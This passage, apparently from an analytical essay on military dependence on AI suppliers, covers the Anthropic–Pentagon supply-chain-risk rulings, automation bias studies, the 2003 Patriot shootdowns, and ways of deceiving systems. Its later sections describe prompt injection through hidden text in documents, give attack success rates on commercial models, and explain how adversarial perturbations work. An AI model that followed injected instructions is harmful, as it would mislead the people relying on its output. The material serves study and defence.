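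Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In her reading, § 3252 applies to covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly refused certain contract terms. She reasoned that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly, even if this leads the Pentagon to doubt its trustworthiness. She found that officials had not properly considered milder measures and that their reasons looked like a pretext. The day after the designation became final, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

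The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating its design and operation. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the majority held that § 4713 does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had by then dropped its claim about deployed models. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

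In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only intentionally subversive or deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Under a broader reading, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith, simply because officials dislike the restrictions.

The difference between the two laws resembles Baier's distinction between reliance and trust. The supplier's motives matter under § 3252, because an adversary is someone with ill will. Under the majority's version of § 4713, all that matters is whether the product will do what the Pentagon needs. That test makes sense for a buyer, who is no better off when a refusal comes from a principled supplier, but it is much too broad for identifying dangerous suppliers, because every designer decides what a product will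 and won't do. National Law Review points out that the government could now designate a software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or an app developer because it can send out updates.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found retaliation for criticism, while the majority found a contractual dispute and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. They also differed on milder measures. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could prefer a "clean break" to the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time.

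Anthropic therefore won under one law and remains excluded from Pentagon work under the other. A second National Law Review article advises contractors to treat the § 4713 order as binding, despite the permanent injunction in California. The § 4713 order does not cover the federal government outside the Pentagon.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court, Foretek (2026) reported for Law360. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would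 probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

### Satellites, cloud storage, jets and chips

Ukraine's army depends heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea in 2022 as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this. Coverage there had not been on, and Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. In July 2025, Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had coverage switched off in areas including Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even the corrected account of Crimea shows how much power the supplier of a service has, since Musk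 could frustrate an attack without touching anything Ukraine owned.

Microsoft has enforced a contract term by disabling some of a customer's services. In August 2025, the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft acted on press reports and then on its own business records, without looking at the customer's data, so its rule had little force until journalists revealed what was happening. The withdrawal may also have come too late, because the *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved the recordings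 elsewhere.

In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, politicians and commentators in Europe asked whether Washington could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that the aircraft has a kill switch. The chief of defence of Belgium, a buyer of the F-35, said it is not remote-controlled.

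No public evidence contradicts these denials, but they address only one of the four powers. A buyer who asks only about a switch may miss the supplier's power to withhold support, which matters more. F-35 operators need spare parts, software updates and mission data files, which help the aircraft identify enemy radars. Much of the work on those files takes place at laboratories on a US air base in Florida. If Washington stopped providing this support, the jets could still take off the next morning, but they would become harder to maintain and less able to recognise new threats.

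On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip company, to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, and its security chief argued in a blog post that a kill switch would help hackers. China published no proof of either. Its suspicion still had some basis, because Nvidia would have to add tracking functions if Congress passed a law requiring them.

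The F-35 buyers and the Chinese regulator feared a foreign government more than they feared the manufacturer. A customer abroad has to consider what the supplier's government might order the company to do, however honest the company is. The Anthropic dispute is unusual because a government feared a company from its own country.

### From "could interfere" to "cannot be trusted"

Part of the government's case against Anthropic was that the Pentagon cannot trust the company because it could tamper with a future model. That reason alone is not enough, since anyone in a position of trust could do harm. If it were enough, the Pentagon could trust none of its software suppliers, as Lin's remark about other vendors implies.

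The government needs a further premise, either that Anthropic is likely to interfere or that the damage would be so great that even a small risk is too much. The second is more promising. Suppose that an army prefers supplier A's model to supplier B's and values the advantage at 1 unit, while sabotage in wartime would cost it 1,000 units. These numbers are invented. The army should then switch to B if it thinks A is more likely than B to commit sabotage by more than

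1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 percentage points.

An army could therefore have good reason to leave supplier A even if it considers A almost certainly honest. But this depends on how the risk from A compares with the risk from B. If B could tamper with its updates just as easily, the army needs some reason to think that A is more likely to do it.

The Pentagon's reasons were Anthropic's refusal of its terms, its statements to the press, and the executive's question about an operation. They show that the company has strong views about how the military should use its product, and perhaps such a company is slightly more likely to interfere in a crisis than one with no views. But open refusal is weak evidence that a company would commit secret sabotage, because a saboteur would do better to accept every term, keep quiet and win the contract.

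A customer can have a good reason to switch suppliers without having a reason to label the old one a security risk. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The company objects to the use of a law that it says Congress wrote to stop sabotage by hostile actors. The government's best reply is that if it only stopped buying from Anthropic directly, Claude would remain in other contractors' products. Lin doubted this, because ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontractors and Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem.

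### Whether open restrictions make a supplier more trustworthy

One could instead conclude that a supplier that states its limits openly deserves more trust than one that accepts everything, because a customer can plan around a limit it knows about. Anthropic also risked substantial revenue by keeping its two restrictions. Its chief financial officer estimated that the designation could cut 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. A company willing to take that risk is probably sincere about its limits.

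The restriction on autonomous warfare is also partly a warning about a fault in the models. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. ARI wants suppliers to disclose similar information before a sale, and a supplier that kept quiet about such a weakness would deserve less trust. The argument about surveillance, by contrast, depends largely on a view about gaps in American law. A company is entitled to hold that view and bargain over it, but building the model gives it less special authority on the law than on how the model fails.

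A supplier's openness about its restrictions is good evidence of honesty, but it doesn't show that the product will meet an army's needs. A supplier that discloses two restrictions could still have an undisclosed third, or add one later as its opinions or leadership change. A restriction may also protect people other than the customer. Americans worried about surveillance have reason to trust a company more for refusing to assist it, but a general who wants the refused function can only conclude that the company is honest about not providing it.

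The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also make suppliers less open. MeriTalk reports that 17 former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, warned in a brief supporting a rehearing that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Some suppliers might respond by abandoning their restrictions, which is presumably what the Pentagon wants. Others might stop telling the Pentagon about weaknesses in their models.

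### Ways to depend less on one supplier

A state can try to make what it needs at home. This removes a foreign government's hold over the supplier, which was the main worry about the F-35 and the H20. It also gives the state legal powers over the company, as Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act shows. But a domestic supplier can still disagree with its government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Few states could build everything themselves. A country that trains its own model on imported chips still depends on foreign suppliers, although it can keep using the chips it has if deliveries stop.

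Another remedy is for the army to run its own copy of the system on its own computers. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon already had much of this protection, because the company could not reach a deployed model. A local copy prevents the supplier from cutting off service in the middle of an operation and lets the army refuse updates it does not want. The army still cannot remove the model's built-in limits unless it has the skill and the right to retrain it. Having a copy also does not reveal what is inside it, just as China has questions about chips it already has. If the army refuses all updates for fear of tampering, it also misses repairs, and the copy becomes outdated. At some point it has to choose between keeping a model it knows and trusting the supplier's claim that a newer one is better.

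Buying from several suppliers protects against the withdrawal of any one of them, but only if they can replace one another. Suppose that each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of withdrawing during a war, and that they decide independently. If the army needs all three, because one provides the model, another the cloud and a third the satellite link, the chance that at least one withdraws is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 14%.

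If each could do the whole job alone, the army would lose the capability only if all three withdrew, and the chance of that is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%,

or 1 in 8,000. The same number of suppliers can therefore make an army much safer or less safe. These percentages are invented too, and 1 in 8,000 is far too low if the suppliers rent the same data centres or answer to the same government.

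Replacements also have to be ready. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which is longer than many military campaigns. A commander whose system has just stopped has little use for an alternative that still needs security approval, new data connections and retrained staff.

Having several suppliers also weakens the restrictions that any one of them imposes. According to the *Guardian*'s sources, the Israeli unit planned to move its recordings from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's. An army that can easily change suppliers is safe from a capricious owner who cuts off its communications, but it can also get around a company that objects to mass surveillance. If a state wants limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons to apply whichever supplier its army uses, it has to put them into law.

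## Operators who rely too much or too little

A person usually has to approve what a system recommends. This approval works as a safeguard only if operators reject bad advice and accept good advice, and they can fail at either.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite other available evidence that should have raised doubt. An officer makes an error of commission if he approves a strike on a farm vehicle that software has marked as a military truck, even though the video shows hay bales on the back. If he overlooks a real truck because the software raised no alert, he makes an error of omission.

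The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

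Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its performance in the situation warrants. An operator who always follows a system that is right 19 times in 20 will still be wrong one time in 20, without being biased. To show bias, one must show that the operator ignored a reason to doubt the machine.

An officer often has no independent reason to doubt a target, because everything he knows about it came from the machine. If one in 20 of the targets a system proposes is a mistake, and an officer with a separate drone feed catches nine in ten of those mistakes, he will wrongly approve one proposed target in 200. An officer who sees only the system's box, label and score may catch none of the mistakes, and so wrongly approve one in 20. General knowledge sometimes helps, as when a Soviet officer in 1983 doubted a satellite warning because a real American attack would have involved more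 missiles. But an officer looking at one vehicle among hundreds seldom has similar knowledge to help him judge the target.

### Experiments with friend and foe

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults respond to a machine's advice, surveying 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds.

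In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still in training. They also randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% for people with a little more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, beginners' tendency to overestimate how much they understand. In their view, complete novices are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better calibrated.

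The data support the shape of the curve better than this explanation of it. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the low rate among knowledgeable people could mean that they ignored good advice. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and it makes sense for someone who is guessing to adopt a well-tested adviser's answer. Few participants were at the knowledgeable end. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

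In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. This time they measured automation bias more directly, by counting how often participants switched to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

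The public did so in 9.0% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the cadets in 3.9%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two.

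This is good news for armies, but it is hard to say what caused it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but admit they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at an American academy that selects its students, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became common in between. Kahn and colleagues think this gap matters little because the average person still knows little about AI, but that is doubtful for university-educated people in their early twenties. Background in AI did not predict errors once the researchers accounted for the other differences, so the cadets' better knowledge of AI may not be what protected them.

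The study's figures on algorithm aversion are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But the AI gave correct advice in only about half of the rounds, so by these figures people rejected correct advice about nine times in ten when they received it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so they can hardly have started with the wrong answer and stuck to it that often. The count probably includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and so had nothing to change.

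### What officers say they would trust

Officers also have opinions about machines before they use one. *Trust but verify*, a commentary by Lushenko (2024), describes an October 2023 survey of nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Navy war colleges. The US military picks its generals and admirals from such officers. Each officer read descriptions of nine imaginary AI systems in a war against a near-equal power and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust working with each. The systems differed at random in how the military used them, what they achieved and who oversaw them.

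Overall, the officers were sceptical. They trusted a system more if it was not lethal, humans supervised it and it seldom misidentified targets. They also cared whether it spared civilians, protected their own troops, helped the mission and complied with international law. Weak oversight lowered their trust even when they read that China or Russia was adopting similar technology. One officer wanted more than 95% precision from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

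A month later, Lushenko put similar questions to nearly 500 university students training to become officers. They were more trusting than the senior officers, and more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed a lot to the mission. This is a reason not to assume that young officers in general will be cautious. It does not contradict the West Point result, because someone can be willing to work with an imperfect system and still check its answers carefully.

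Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a system will perform as expected, but some of the factors that raised the officers' trust have little to do with performance. For example, a system can comply with the law and still misread a picture. Human supervision is a particularly problematic reason to trust a system, because the supervisor may be relying on it too. A commander might trust an output because an analyst reviewed it, when the analyst accepted it without checking because the system is usually right.

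The public also wants a human involved. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Such surveys help explain why governments promise human approval, but they do not measure how well that approval works.

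### From a survey to a battle

The experiments on aircraft assigned advice at random, so they can show that a particular change, such as calling the adviser well tested, alters what people do, but not how often it would happen in combat. Nobody died if a participant chose wrongly. Participants worked without a commander, a team or months of experience with the adviser, and its advice was wrong about half of the time, which no army would accept from a real system. The experiments also leave out errors of omission, because participants could act only when the machine had raised an alert.

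Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do this kind of task, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The West Point study has since found a large difference, so the survey of the public is a poor guide to how soldiers would behave. A survey of cadets may be an equally poor guide to how a tired crew would behave after using the same system for a year.

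### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies them, and its crew can fire missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. Patriot also sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure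 that its cockpit instruments did not show.

The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules allowed. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Later in the campaign, another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile.

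The crews had good reason to think highly of Patriot. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them did any damage. Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 of the 41,000 missions that coalition aircraft flew in the same 30 days. But US Patriot units fired on only 11 objects in the whole campaign, as Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, so the two aircraft made up 18% of the objects they fired on.

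The two mistakes therefore look negligible or alarming depending on what they are compared with, and 18% is the relevant figure for a crew about to fire. That figure would have been far lower if Iraq had launched hundreds of missiles and few friendly aircraft had been flying. The Defense Science Board says that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks and that the army had trained crews to trust the software, but crews in Iraq needed to doubt it more.

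The crew that fired on the Tornado less clearly showed automation bias, because they had little evidence beyond the system's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The lack of a friendly identification signal was not independent evidence, because the software had already used it to classify the aircraft.

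Hawley reports that the army had evidence from operational tests that Patriot's software misclassified aircraft, but that this information never reached crew training. Training consisted largely of routine drills, in a culture that valued "trusting the system without question". According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

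Hawley calls the result automation bias, but warns against blaming the crews too much, because they did what the army had taught them. He traces the problem to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them.

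### When a rival aims at the operator

Nobody had deceived Patriot, but a rival could try to cause the same kind of mistake. An attacker who can make a system produce false output will want the output to look normal. If a false target has the usual format and an ordinary score, and appears among a hundred real ones, the operator has no reason to check it more closely.

Operators stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An army that improves its software may therefore make its operators easier to deceive.

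An attacker can also cause errors so obvious that operators abandon a sound system. Suppose a machine misidentifies 5% of aircraft, and its operators, working alone, misidentify 20%. If a few spectacular failures persuade them to switch it off, the error rate quadruples, and the attacker needs no further access. A believable rumour that the system is compromised might have the same effect. Switching it off could still be reasonable, because the operators cannot tell from the screen whether the intruder has gone.

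Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that security researchers have neglected how people react to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misjudges them. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on such examples and found only nine that dealt with human reactions in any depth. They also argue that an attack that fools the model is only halfway successful, because the model's user may still reject the result. Every obvious error also makes the user more cautious, so an attacker who strikes too often defeats his own purpose.

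They tested this in a simulation of ten decisions in a row. The simulated model was right 80% of the time and the simulated person 90%. The person's reliance on the model rose after good results and fell after bad ones, and when it dropped below a certain level, the person decided without the model. More attacks did not always do more damage. Attacks did more harm when the person was less accurate or relied on the model more readily.

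No real people took part, so the simulation shows what follows if trust rises and falls by these rules, but not whether operators' trust does so. Fan and colleagues support the rules with earlier research on how people rely on AI, and acknowledge that their model of human behaviour is simplified. They also assume the worst case, an attacker who knows exactly how the user's trust works. In their main setting, the person is more accurate than the AI model, so losing trust in it protects the person. The opposite may be true in missile defence, where no crew could track a heavy attack by hand and destroying the operators' confidence could be the more damaging attack.

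### Making approval worth more

Better training is the most commonly proposed remedy. Hawley quotes a Defense Science Board recommendation that Patriot crews practise on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises". Crews who have been fooled in an exercise know that a normal-looking screen can be wrong. But if exercises contain far more false targets than real operations do, crews may learn to reject good advice. Training also cannot supply missing information. A better-trained crew might have asked more questions about the Tornado, but would still have had a poor connection to the people who could answer them.

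Another idea is to show operators how uncertain the system is. A Patriot display might have indicated that the Tornado met only very broad criteria. This should help most with honest mistakes and less against an attacker, because the uncertainty score comes from the same model, and a model that has been fooled can report high confidence in a wrong answer. Explanations also have drawbacks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Fan and colleagues add that too many warnings could make users needlessly suspicious.

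Independent information is the best of these remedies, because it gives an operator grounds to reject a false output and to keep using a sound system after a scare. The British inquiry thought that a better view of the wider situation would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Defense Science Board found that the links between air-defence systems were far worse than people assumed, so that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". A second source also means that an attacker has to falsify two things consistently, but the sources must be separate, since two reports that draw on the same sensor or chatbot are only one source.

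Operators also need time to consult that information. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the object had been a real missile, it might have killed the Patriot crew because of that delay. The board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, even though a heavy attack calls for automatic fire. An army can allow for both by deciding in advance when the machine may fire automatically, for instance only when many missiles are coming in and friendly aircraft are staying away.

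Few decisions are as urgent as that. Officers deciding whether to bomb a building or board a ship can often wait for someone to look at the original pictures or messages, as US officials reportedly did before they called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. Software like Maven saves hours of work on each target. Commanders can spend those hours checking targets or striking more of them.

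## Deceiving a system that works as designed

A rival can deceive a machine without breaking into it, by changing the signals, scenes or documents that reach it. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the machine afterwards.

### What an attacker can falsify

Spoofing means sending false signals that a sensor or receiver processes as real. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very faint radio signals, so a stronger transmitter that imitates them can give it a false position. Jamming is cruder because it only drowns out the signals with noise, and a drone can usually detect that it has lost its position. If the drone is spoofed instead, it keeps flying with the wrong position.

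An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly altered to cause a model to make a mistake. For example, if a truck has an odd pattern painted on its roof, the camera records both the truck and the pattern correctly, but the model misinterprets the picture.

An attacker can also feed false reports to a decision-support system. In the war with Iran, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An opponent could try to plant false data in any of these sources, such as radio traffic from an empty building. They would not need to know anything about the model, because even sound reasoning from a false report can lead to a false conclusion. Homeland Security News Wire points out that such a system becomes more useful and more exposed as it takes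 in more data, and that AI makes it easy to forge images and documents in bulk.

Hidden instructions work only on systems that contain a language model. The model receives its user's request and the documents it should summarise as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. If a document contains an instruction, such as to leave a certain ship out of the summary, the model may follow it. Security engineers call this prompt injection, and it already happens outside laboratories. In July 2025, Nikkei reported that 17 research papers posted online contained hidden instructions, some in white text, for AI reviewers to praise the work.

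Behavioural hacking exploits a system's predictable responses, and it can work even when everything the system detects is true. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat turns away whenever a fishing boat comes within 200 metres. A rival who has noticed this can use a fishing boat to steer it. In his interview with Increment, Danks uses the term more widely to include false inputs, which he also calls "passive hacking", and tricking people into doing something that damages the system.

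In a crisis, a rival might use behavioural hacking to provoke an attack. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that a robot programmed to shoot only in self-defence could still fire when its owners wished it hadn't. A state that wanted a pretext for war could try to make this happen.

### Why a small change can mislead a model

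Imagine a model that multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +1 or −1 and adds up the results. It marks an object as a truck if the total is above zero, and a certain truck scores 5. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input that has a weight of +1 by 0.01, and raises every input that has a weight of −1 by 0.01. Each change takes 0.01 off the total, so together they take off

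1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

The score falls from 5 to −5, and the truck is no longer marked. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1, no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the scale.

Ordinary noise of the same size does almost nothing. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about

0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.3.

The attacker's change is over 30 times as large because every part of it pushes in the same direction. A model can therefore pass every trial with dusty lenses and poor light and still fail when an attacker designs the interference.

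Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that a trained image model, though not a simple sum, behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. In their best-known example, a change too faint to see made a model label a photo of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

The attacker has to know how to change each input to push the system towards an error. If he cannot get the model's weights, he can practise on a different model built for the same task, because models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warn that this makes any army that adapts a public model to military use vulnerable. Adapting the model changes only a small part of the network, so an opponent can download the original and look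 for weaknesses that the military version probably shares.

### What laboratories have measured

Recent image models are still vulnerable. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on commercial models whose weights the researchers could not see. They used open models to alter pictures so that each commercial model would describe a different picture, chosen in advance. The attack succeeded in 100% of attempts on GPT-5, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Claude 4.0. The previous version had reached 98%, 83% and 8% on the same models. The success rate on Claude nearly quadrupled because the attack improved, so a low rate may only mean that nobody has yet tried a better attack.

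These percentages do not apply on a battlefield. The researchers edited image files directly, but an army would have to paint a real truck, and a drone would film it from changing angles and distances in changing light.

Laboratory tests of hidden instructions match field conditions more closely, because an attacker can put the same text in a real document. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest against 22 AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, got an agent to break its rules. An attacker needs only one success, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more robust.

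Anthropic's published tests of its own models give similar results. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one of 10 attempts succeeded in 33.6% of cases, and at least one of 100 in 63.0%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be over 99%, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

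How often attacks succeed also depends on the task. In the company's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, attacks on a restricted coding task never succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Given 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A military system that only summarises approved documents is therefore likely to be safer than one that browses and acts, though nobody has published comparable figures for a classified system.

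*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports the clearest experiment on behavioural hacking. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to defend. Every move was legal and visible. A strong amateur later learned the method and beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

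Attackers have an unusual advantage in Go because they can play millions of practice games against an exact copy of their opponent. A rival who has seen a patrol boat only a few times has much less to learn from. Still, the experiment shows that a system can perform extremely well against normal opponents without being hard to trick.

### False positions in the air and at sea

The best field evidence concerns satellite navigation. Russian jamming in Ukraine cut the hit rate of Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS, to below 10%, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments that the *Washington Post* reported in May 2024. Ukraine stopped using the shells. Their guidance worked as designed, but the designers had assumed that it would receive a GPS signal, and the jamming drowned that signal out.

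Spoofing is also common. *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), by the Washington research group C4ADS, reports 9,883 suspected cases affecting 1,311 civilian ships in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria over about three years. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Most of these ships and aircraft were probably not the intended targets. Armies often spoof signals to protect a site from drones, and any receiver in range picks up the false signals.

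A ship can also broadcast false information about itself. Large ships send out their identity and position by radio so that others can avoid them, and the system accepts whatever they send. Militarnyi's *Vantor's AI Helped Detect Iranian Tanker after it was Seized by USA* reports that the tanker *Skipper*, which the United States seized off Venezuela on 10 December 2025, had sailed under a false flag and sent out false positions. Software that relied on those broadcasts would have put the tanker in the wrong place even if its calculations were correct.

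There is less evidence that anyone has deceived image models in war. Russia has covered parked bombers with car tyres, and Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Her account is credible because she worked with such models, but she gave no failure rates. Tyres are also visible, so they are closer to old-fashioned camouflage than to the faint changes that researchers study.

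### The drone Iran captured in 2011

In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that appeared almost intact. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's link to its operators and then spoofed its GPS, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. He said its underside was damaged because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres. American officials blamed a malfunction.

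The drone was certainly captured, but how is disputed. Its good condition is consistent with the engineer's story, but also with the drone losing contact and gliding down. The military GPS signal is encrypted, which makes it very hard to imitate, and a drone of this kind would normally also carry motion sensors that estimate its position without GPS. Spoofers might have got around the encryption if jamming had made the receiver fall back on the open civilian signal, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

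In 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas made the claim somewhat more plausible by spoofing a small civilian helicopter drone in a test in New Mexico and making it drop towards the ground. The helicopter used only the open signal, so the test proves that spoofers can take over a drone, but not that Iran took over the American one. Both governments also had reasons to prefer their own version. Iran gained prestige by claiming a technical success, and the United States would not have wanted to admit that its drones had such a weakness.

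### The Chinese ship and its cargo

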